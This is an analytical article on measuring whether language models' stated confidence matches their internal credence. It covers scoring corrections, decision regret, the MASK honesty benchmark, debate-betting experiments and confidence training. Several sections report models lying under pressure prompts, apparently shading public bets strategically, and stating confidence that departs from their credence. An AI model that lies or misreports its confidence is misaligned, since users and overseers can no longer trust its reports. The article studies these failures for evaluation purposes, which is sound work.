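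Leaving out the correction can change which model scores best, because it doesn't add the same constant to every score. In Ferro's example, an event has a probability of 0.25. With two runs per forecast, a simulation that never produces the event gets the best uncorrected score. With eight runs, the best score goes to one that produces it 21% of the time. By the same algebra, an evaluator who used uncorrected gaps to choose among models that all state 25% would favour those whose answers vary too little.

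The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that the evaluator chose the answer before counting matches. If the evaluator instead picks the most common of ten sampled answers, its frequency in those samples will on average be too high, because some of its lead is due to luck.

The model's stated confidence can also be noisy, and Ferro's formula doesn't correct for that. An evaluator can deal with both kinds of noise by collecting two independent sets of reports and samples for each question, finding the gap between report and frequency in each set, and multiplying the two gaps instead of squaring one. If the gaps are 0.15 and −0.05, the product is −0.0075. Chance errors in the two sets are unrelated, so they cancel when the products are averaged over many questions, while a lasting gap does not.

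Estimates of credence error need a similar correction. If 12 of 20 answers with a credence of 0.7 are right, the squared calibration gap is 0.01, but the correction that Kumar and colleagues analyse subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 / 19 = 0.013. That leaves no sign of miscalibration. In their tests on image classifiers, the corrected estimates were closer to the true error, especially with many groups or few examples. Signed averages don't need either correction because the noise in them already cancels.

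### Splitting the cost of a decision

Another way to split the error is by the loss it causes. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues consider a decision with known losses and a known true probability, *p*\*, where *L*(*a*, *p*\*) is the expected loss of action *a*. They compare three actions: the one the model takes (*a*), the one that would be best if the model's reported probability were correct (*a*ʳ), and the one that is best given *p*\* (*a*\*).

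total regret = *L*(*a*, *p*\*) − *L*(*a*\*, *p*\*)

belief loss = *L*(*a*ʳ, *p*\*) − *L*(*a*\*, *p*\*)

optimisation residual = *L*(*a*, *p*\*) − *L*(*a*ʳ, *p*\*)

The last two add up to total regret, with no cross term.

Suppose a missed case of disease carries a loss of 8 and a false alarm a loss of 2, so a doctor should treat the patient if the probability of disease is above 0.2. The true probability is 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from treating and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 from not treating. A model reports 0.1, which implies not treating, so its belief loss is 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0. If it doesn't treat, its total regret is also 1.0 and the residual is zero. If it does treat, its total regret is zero and the residual is −1.0, because its decision was better than the one its report implied.

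To test language models, Sun and colleagues built problems from tables of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The chance of the outcome depended only on how many features were present, and the outcome frequencies in the table matched those chances exactly. In separate prompts, a model estimated the probability for a new case and made a decision under each of nine cost schedules, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They averaged the model's estimates over five orderings of each table and divided each regret by the largest possible under that schedule.

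With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning made no costly errors. Differences appeared as the tables grew. The results with five features were as follows (the parts may not add up because of rounding).

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
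| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | High | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
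| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimal | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mainly by making their decisions more consistent with their reports. It didn't improve the reports, and belief loss roughly doubled in the two smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash made better decisions than its reports implied, and the 95% interval for its residual excludes zero.

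Credence error and reporting error can each appear in either belief loss or the residual because, as Sun and colleagues warn, a reported probability may not be the model's true belief. Suppose the model that treated the patient had a correct credence of 0.3 but reported 0.1. Its belief loss of 1.0 would be entirely a reporting error. Now suppose a model has a mistaken credence of 0.1, reports the correct 0.3 and, acting on its credence, doesn't treat. Its belief loss is zero and its residual is 1.0, although the loss came from a false belief.

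In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities, without the original table, and asked only for the decisions. With medium reasoning, its choices agreed with those probabilities 100% of the time, compared with 98.4% when it worked from the table. It could evidently apply the costs, so its small residual probably arose because the probability behind a decision sometimes differed from the one it reported. Without reasoning, agreement was 87.7% with the probabilities supplied and 87.0% from the table, so that residual more likely came from poor use of the costs.

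They also inferred a credence from the threshold at which a model switched from one decision to the other. This works only if the model switches exactly once. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always did, but with five features, Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in only 45% of cases. In the rest, its decisions didn't correspond to any credence.

Belief loss also depends on what counts as the true probability. The tables did not include the rule that only the number of features mattered, so a model could reasonably have relied on past cases that matched the new one exactly. When Sun and colleagues used the frequency in those exact matches as the standard, average regret with five features fell by 25%. For GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero, which suggests that most of that model's apparent belief error came from a different but defensible reading of the evidence.

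Training Qwen3-8B to report accurate probabilities on a weather task improved its reports much more than its decisions. Belief loss fell by 0.125, but total regret fell by only 0.024 because the residual rose by 0.101. Training may have changed what the model said without changing the credence it acted on, or the model may have failed to apply a better credence.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decodes an agent's belief and infers its preferences instead of relying on the agent's reports. It divides regret into two parts, the belief-action gap and the value of knowing the true state. In one comparison, reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268 while the decoded belief became less certain. An error in the decoded belief or the inferred preferences would also appear as a gap between belief and action.

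### When an evaluator can make the split

Part of the difficulty is that there are more unknowns than equations. Stated confidence and accuracy give one equation, average overconfidence equals average reporting error plus average credence error, with both errors unknown. Each measure of credence adds an equation but also an unknown, its own bias. Four measures give four equations with five unknowns, the average credence and the four biases. Comparing the measures shows how much their biases differ but not how large any of them is. The evaluator has to assume something the data can't establish, such as that one particular measure is unbiased.

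That assumption is easiest to defend when the measure's scale doesn't come from the answer key or the model's statements, as when researchers use draws from a bag with known contents to interpret bets.

The stated confidence, the measured credence and the outcome must also be about the same proposition at the same point in the conversation. If stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* claims, then the difference between stated confidence and credence isn't a reporting error, because the two are different quantities.

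A bet can reveal a model's credence only if the stakes don't change it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) lists beliefs distorted by stakes as one reason a model may choose badly. It suggests checking for this by first asking for a probability from the evidence alone, then varying only the costs and the wording while keeping the evidence fixed. If a model puts the chance of disease at 0.6 when nothing depends on it and at 0.75 when a missed case would be fatal, a high-stakes bet doesn't reveal its original credence of 0.6.

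Changes in reporting error are easier to identify than its level. Suppose that under a new prompt a model's stated confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.90, while its answer frequency rises from 0.70 to 0.72. If answer frequency has the same bias as a measure of credence under both prompts, reporting error has risen by 0.08, even though its original value is unknown.

### Reporting a range

If no single measure is clearly unbiased, the evaluator can calculate the split with each defensible measure and report the extremes. In the example with four measures, as the reporting error rises from −0.05 to 0.25, the credence error falls from 0.30 to 0.00, because the two always add up to the model's overconfidence of 0.25. Excluding the probe, whose average came from the answer key, narrows the reporting error to between −0.05 and 0.20. That range still includes zero, so the evaluator can say that the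 model is overconfident by 0.25 but not that it exaggerates its credence.

Sampling error widens the range. If the 95% interval for the average answer frequency runs from 0.76 to 0.84, that measure alone is compatible with a reporting error of 0.06 to 0.14. The evaluator should extend each end of the range by the uncertainty in the measure that produced it.

Such a range isn't a confidence interval for the true reporting error, because all the measures could be wrong in the same direction. Without any assumptions, a stated confidence of 0.9 is compatible with any credence from 0 to 1, and so with any reporting error from −0.1 to 0.9.

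A range of estimates can still show the direction of the reporting error. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long reasoning examples, using graduate-level questions and two measures of internal confidence. The original model's decisiveness was 0.804 and its internal confidence was 0.841 or 0.739, so its reporting error was between −0.04 and 0.07, and the direction was unclear. The retrained model's decisiveness was 0.463 and its internal confidence was 0.888 or 0.787, so its error was between −0.43 and −0.32. By both measures, the retrained model expressed much less confidence than it had internally. However, both measures use token probabilities, so they could share a bias, and phrases such as "let me check that" may be a reasoning habit rather than a report of doubt.

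## When pressure or training distorts the measures

An evaluator can measure a model's credence from its own words if they are collected when the model has no reason to mislead. The evaluator asks a neutral question and takes the answer as the model's belief, then puts the model in a situation that rewards a different answer and compares the two answers. This requires neither bets nor access to the model's internals.

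### Answers with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* applies this method to 1,500 cases. Each case has a proposition about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a motive to misstate it. The evaluator also asks the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, the evaluator adds two indirect questions. Another language model then reads the replies and records the claim made in each.

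The benchmark credits the model with a belief only if its neutral answers agree, and counts a lie only if the model has a belief and asserts something else under pressure. It records inconsistent neutral answers as "no belief" and evasive replies as evasions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in one group of cases, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something false. The benchmark asks no belief questions in these cases because the facts are already in the prompt.

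Among ten well-known models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role afterwards and asked whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases. This gives the method some support, although the follow-up is also an unpressured answer and could share the same faults.

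The benchmark's honesty score is 1 minus the share of cases in which a model lies. This favours models with unstable beliefs, because only contradicting a stable belief counts as a lie. Suppose two models each contradict 60% of their stable beliefs, but one has a stable belief in 50% of cases and the other in 90%. The first lies in 30% of cases and the second in 54%. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so the scoring may explain part of the benchmark's finding that models trained with more computing power were less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60). Dividing the number of lies by the number of cases with a stable belief would remove this effect.

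### When the belief is a degree

The benchmark treats belief as yes or no, so it can't distinguish a credence of 0.55 from one of 0.99. If models with these credences in a claim both answer "no" under pressure, it records two identical lies, although the first model had a credence of 0.45 in its answer. The benchmark also misses exaggeration. If a model with a credence of 0.6 says under pressure that all the evidence proves the claim, it overstates its confidence by 0.4 but still passes, because it asserts the same claim with and without pressure.

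The consistency check also tends to remove the uncertain cases. If a model answers "yes" 95% of the time, three independent answers will agree about 86% of the time. If it answers "yes" 80% of the time, they will agree only 52% of the time.

An evaluator can adapt the method by asking for a probability in both situations. Suppose a model states an average of 70% over three neutral conversations and 90% over three in which its employer wants a confident forecast. If single reports have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as Yamin and colleagues found, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. A 20-point change is therefore unlikely to be noise.

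The change in reported confidence measures the effect of the pressure, which may be only part of the reporting error. If the model's credence was 0.60 throughout, its neutral report was inflated by 0.10 and its pressured report by 0.30. Arghal and colleagues' game has the same limit, because the confidence the model stated outside the game may also have been inflated. A model that inflates its confidence equally in both situations will show no change.

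Pressure can also change what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* avoids prompts containing claims of new evidence, because a model might reasonably believe them. A shift in credence from 0.70 to 0.75 would not change the answer in a yes-or-no test, but it would look like 0.05 of misreporting in a comparison of probabilities. The evaluator should therefore put the same facts in both prompts and vary only the incentive. Even then, an employer's wish for a confident forecast might suggest to the model that the employer knows something.

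### Private reasoning and public bets

Another option is to compare a model's statements with reasoning that its audience can't see. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 to show how likely it thought it was to win, and explained the bet in a private note. They ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups.

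With this design, overconfidence can be measured without an answer key. One side wins each debate, so calibrated bets must average 50 across both sides. When different models debated each other, the bets averaged 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended above 75, which Prasad and Nguyen call logically impossible. That claim is too strong for a single debate, because each side had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both could have had some reason for optimism. But different information can't explain the averages. Even when models debated copies of themselves and the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

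In one set-up, both debaters could see the bets, and the opening average was 63.5. The prompt for these debates in the study's appendix puts the chance of winning at exactly 50%, which the main text doesn't mention. If the models saw that sentence, the right comparison is with the private debates that included it, where the average was 50.0, so making the bets public would have raised them by 13.5 points. If they didn't see it, the right comparison is with the private debates between copies that averaged 64.1, and making the bets public seems to have had no effect.

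Prasad and Nguyen then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each bet matched the confidence expressed in the private note. Only 39% to 52% of the notes contained a number, depending on the set-up, and for the rest the judge had to infer a confidence from the wording. Where the note contained a number, the bet did not match it for 20.4% of the public bets, 17.6% of the private bets between copies and 9.4% of the bets between different models. Chance could easily explain the 2.8-point difference between the public and private figures for copies, since each rests on fewer than 200 bets, though the researchers suggest that models adjusted their public bets strategically.

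The payoffs also gave the models no reason to bet amounts that matched their credence. According to the judge's instructions, the winner received its own bet and its opponent's, and the loser lost its bet. If receiving its own bet meant only getting it back, the best bet was zero at any credence. If the winner instead earned a profit equal to its bet, the best bet was 100 at any credence above 0.5. One model reasoned that it should bet the maximum because its copy was sure to bet a lot, which is a strategy for the game rather than a false statement about its chances.

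Another model called its debate very close and then decided to bet somewhat above 50 to show how confident it was. This looks more like misreporting, but it's still unclear whether the assessment or the bet was its belief. Private reasoning is also output, and training can shape it just as it shapes public statements. Prasad and Nguyen themselves suspect that such reasoning may be an after-the-fact justification. If it is, it can't be used to show that the bets are false. A mismatch is evidence that the model's outputs are inconsistent, and the evaluator needs some other measure to decide which one reflects its belief.

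### Training a model to state a measure

Developers can also remove a gap between stated confidence and a credence measure by training the model to state the measure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the title, the target is based on accuracy rather than answer frequency, so if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its target is 5% even though its answer frequency is 100%.

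The pre-registered plan used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all the targets were therefore high, and the model learned to state high confidence in everything. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. In a follow-up outside the registered plan, training on all 2,000 questions raised AUROC to 0.774. A model trained on randomly shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to the right question.

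Even the successful version stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. The 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and the 95% answers 77.1% of the time, so the stated figures were off by about 17 and 18 points. The model's accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training had changed its answers as well as its confidence, so samples drawn before training no longer described the model.

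The two-stage procedure of Ni and colleagues avoids that problem because it trains a separate component without changing the model's answers. The first stage used agreement among 20 sampled answers to each of more than 560,000 questions, and the second used correctness on as few as 1,000 questions. These were the results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over five sets of questions like those in training:

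| Source of the confidence figure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer frequency from 20 samples | 0.736 |
| First stage only | 0.712 |
| 1,000 questions marked for correctness, no first stage | 0.734 |
| First stage, then 1,000 marked questions | 0.844 |
| First stage, then all 560,000 questions marked | 0.865 |

The first stage produced a figure almost as informative as 20 samples. When the researchers drew only two samples per question, the trained component did better than the samples (0.707 against 0.680), probably because training on many questions averaged out the noise.

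The second stage moved the figures away from answer frequency. On one set of questions that required combining several facts, answer frequency barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554), while the final figures reached 0.821, so they can't just be answer frequency restated. They also come from an added output rather than the model's words, which makes them closer to a probe reading than to the model's own statements.

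In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model's stated confidence directly. They fitted a correctness probe to activations just before the answer, had Qwen3 14B answer trivia questions, and replaced the confidence figures in its responses with the probe's readings. In one response, the model stated 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow). The probe gave 66%, so they changed 85 to 66 in both the reasoning and the final line. They then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 edited responses, and repeated the procedure with other targets.

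| Confidence figure used in training | Calibration error on similar trivia | Average error on three other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| The model's own figure, unedited | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of sampled answers that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Probe reading for that response | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Average probe reading for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

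The probe was the best target for calibration. But it was fitted to an answer key, so its success doesn't show that it measured the model's credence.

### Agreement after training

Training makes stated confidence match the measure whether or not the measure is right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence, but a probe puts its credence at 0.6. An evaluator who trusts the probe will find an exaggeration of 0.3. After training, the model states 60% and the gap disappears. This corrects a real exaggeration if the model's credence was 0.6 all along, but if its credence was 0.9 and hasn't changed, training has turned an honest report into an understatement of 0.3. The evaluator sees the same gap close in both cases, so agreement between the stated confidence and the probe is no longer independent evidence of honesty.

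Xi and colleagues trained separate versions of one model on the probe's readings, on answer frequency and on the original stated confidence. Each version ended up closest to its own target. In the quarter of responses where the original confidence most exceeded the probe's reading, the version trained on the probe differed from that reading by no more than 0.16 on average, while the version trained on the original confidence differed by 0.59. Each version would do well in a test against its own target, but their stated confidences can't all match the same credence.

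Faithfulness scores have the same weakness. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained small models to state their answer frequency. The models' high scores show that the training worked, but they add no evidence that answer frequency matched the models' internal credence.

Private reasoning can also lose its value as a check. Xi and colleagues edited the confidence figures in the reasoning as well as the final ones, and the two differed by more than 20 points in only 0.1% of the trained model's responses that contained both. With ConfTuner, a method that trains only the final figure, the two differed by that much in 28.0%. An evaluator who compared private reasoning with public statements would judge the first model far more honest, even though the main difference is that its training covered both figures.

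### Testing a trained report

A trained report may still be faithful. People learn from correction when to say "probably", and we don't call them insincere for it. Training could likewise teach a model to express a credence it already has. In support of this view, Xi and colleagues' model was much better calibrated on three sets of questions that its training didn't include, where memorised figures would be no use. Its reports must draw on something in the model that carries over to new questions. That could be a credence, but it could also be information about which questions are hard, which the model didn't previously treat as a reason for doubt. Training might also change the credence itself, in which case the new report would honestly express a new belief.

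To distinguish these possibilities, an evaluator needs a measure that played no part in the training. Suppose a model used to state 90% and accept bets that require a credence of at least 75%, but states 60% after training. If it now declines those bets, its credence has probably fallen too. If it still accepts them, the training may have changed only what it says. That is a real possibility, because in Sun and colleagues' weather experiment, training improved a model's reported probabilities much more than its decisions.

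Xi and colleagues ran several checks beyond the training target. The probabilities of mutually exclusive answers to one question should add up to no more than 1. The confidence figures added up to more than 2 on 33.3% of questions for the original model and 13.3% for the trained model. Training made the reports more coherent, but many still could not match any coherent set of credences.

They also changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions, which shouldn't affect a credence. The standard deviation of stated confidence across orders was 0.036 for the model trained on the probe and 0.072 for the one trained on the share of correct samples. It was only 0.018 for the original model, but that model stated about 0.9 for almost every answer, so stability is a useful check only when stated confidence also varies between questions.

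When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its confidence stayed high by every measure, between 0.65 and 0.89. Xi and colleagues treat this as a limitation, which it is for a user who wants calibrated figures. But the high confidence may be a correct report of the model's credence, because a model that firmly holds a misconception should say it is confident. Gemma's training target for a wrong answer repeated ten times was 5%. A model that met this target would be better calibrated, but if it still believed the answer, its report would be false.

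A measure left out of training is useful only if its faults differ from those of the measure used in training. A second correctness probe on another layer would probably agree with the trained reports, because the same kind of answer key shaped both. The evaluator should also repeat every measurement after training, since an old probe may give wrong results on the new model's activations. An outsider evaluating a commercial model may not know which measures the developer trained on, and so should give less weight to agreement with any measure the developer could have used.
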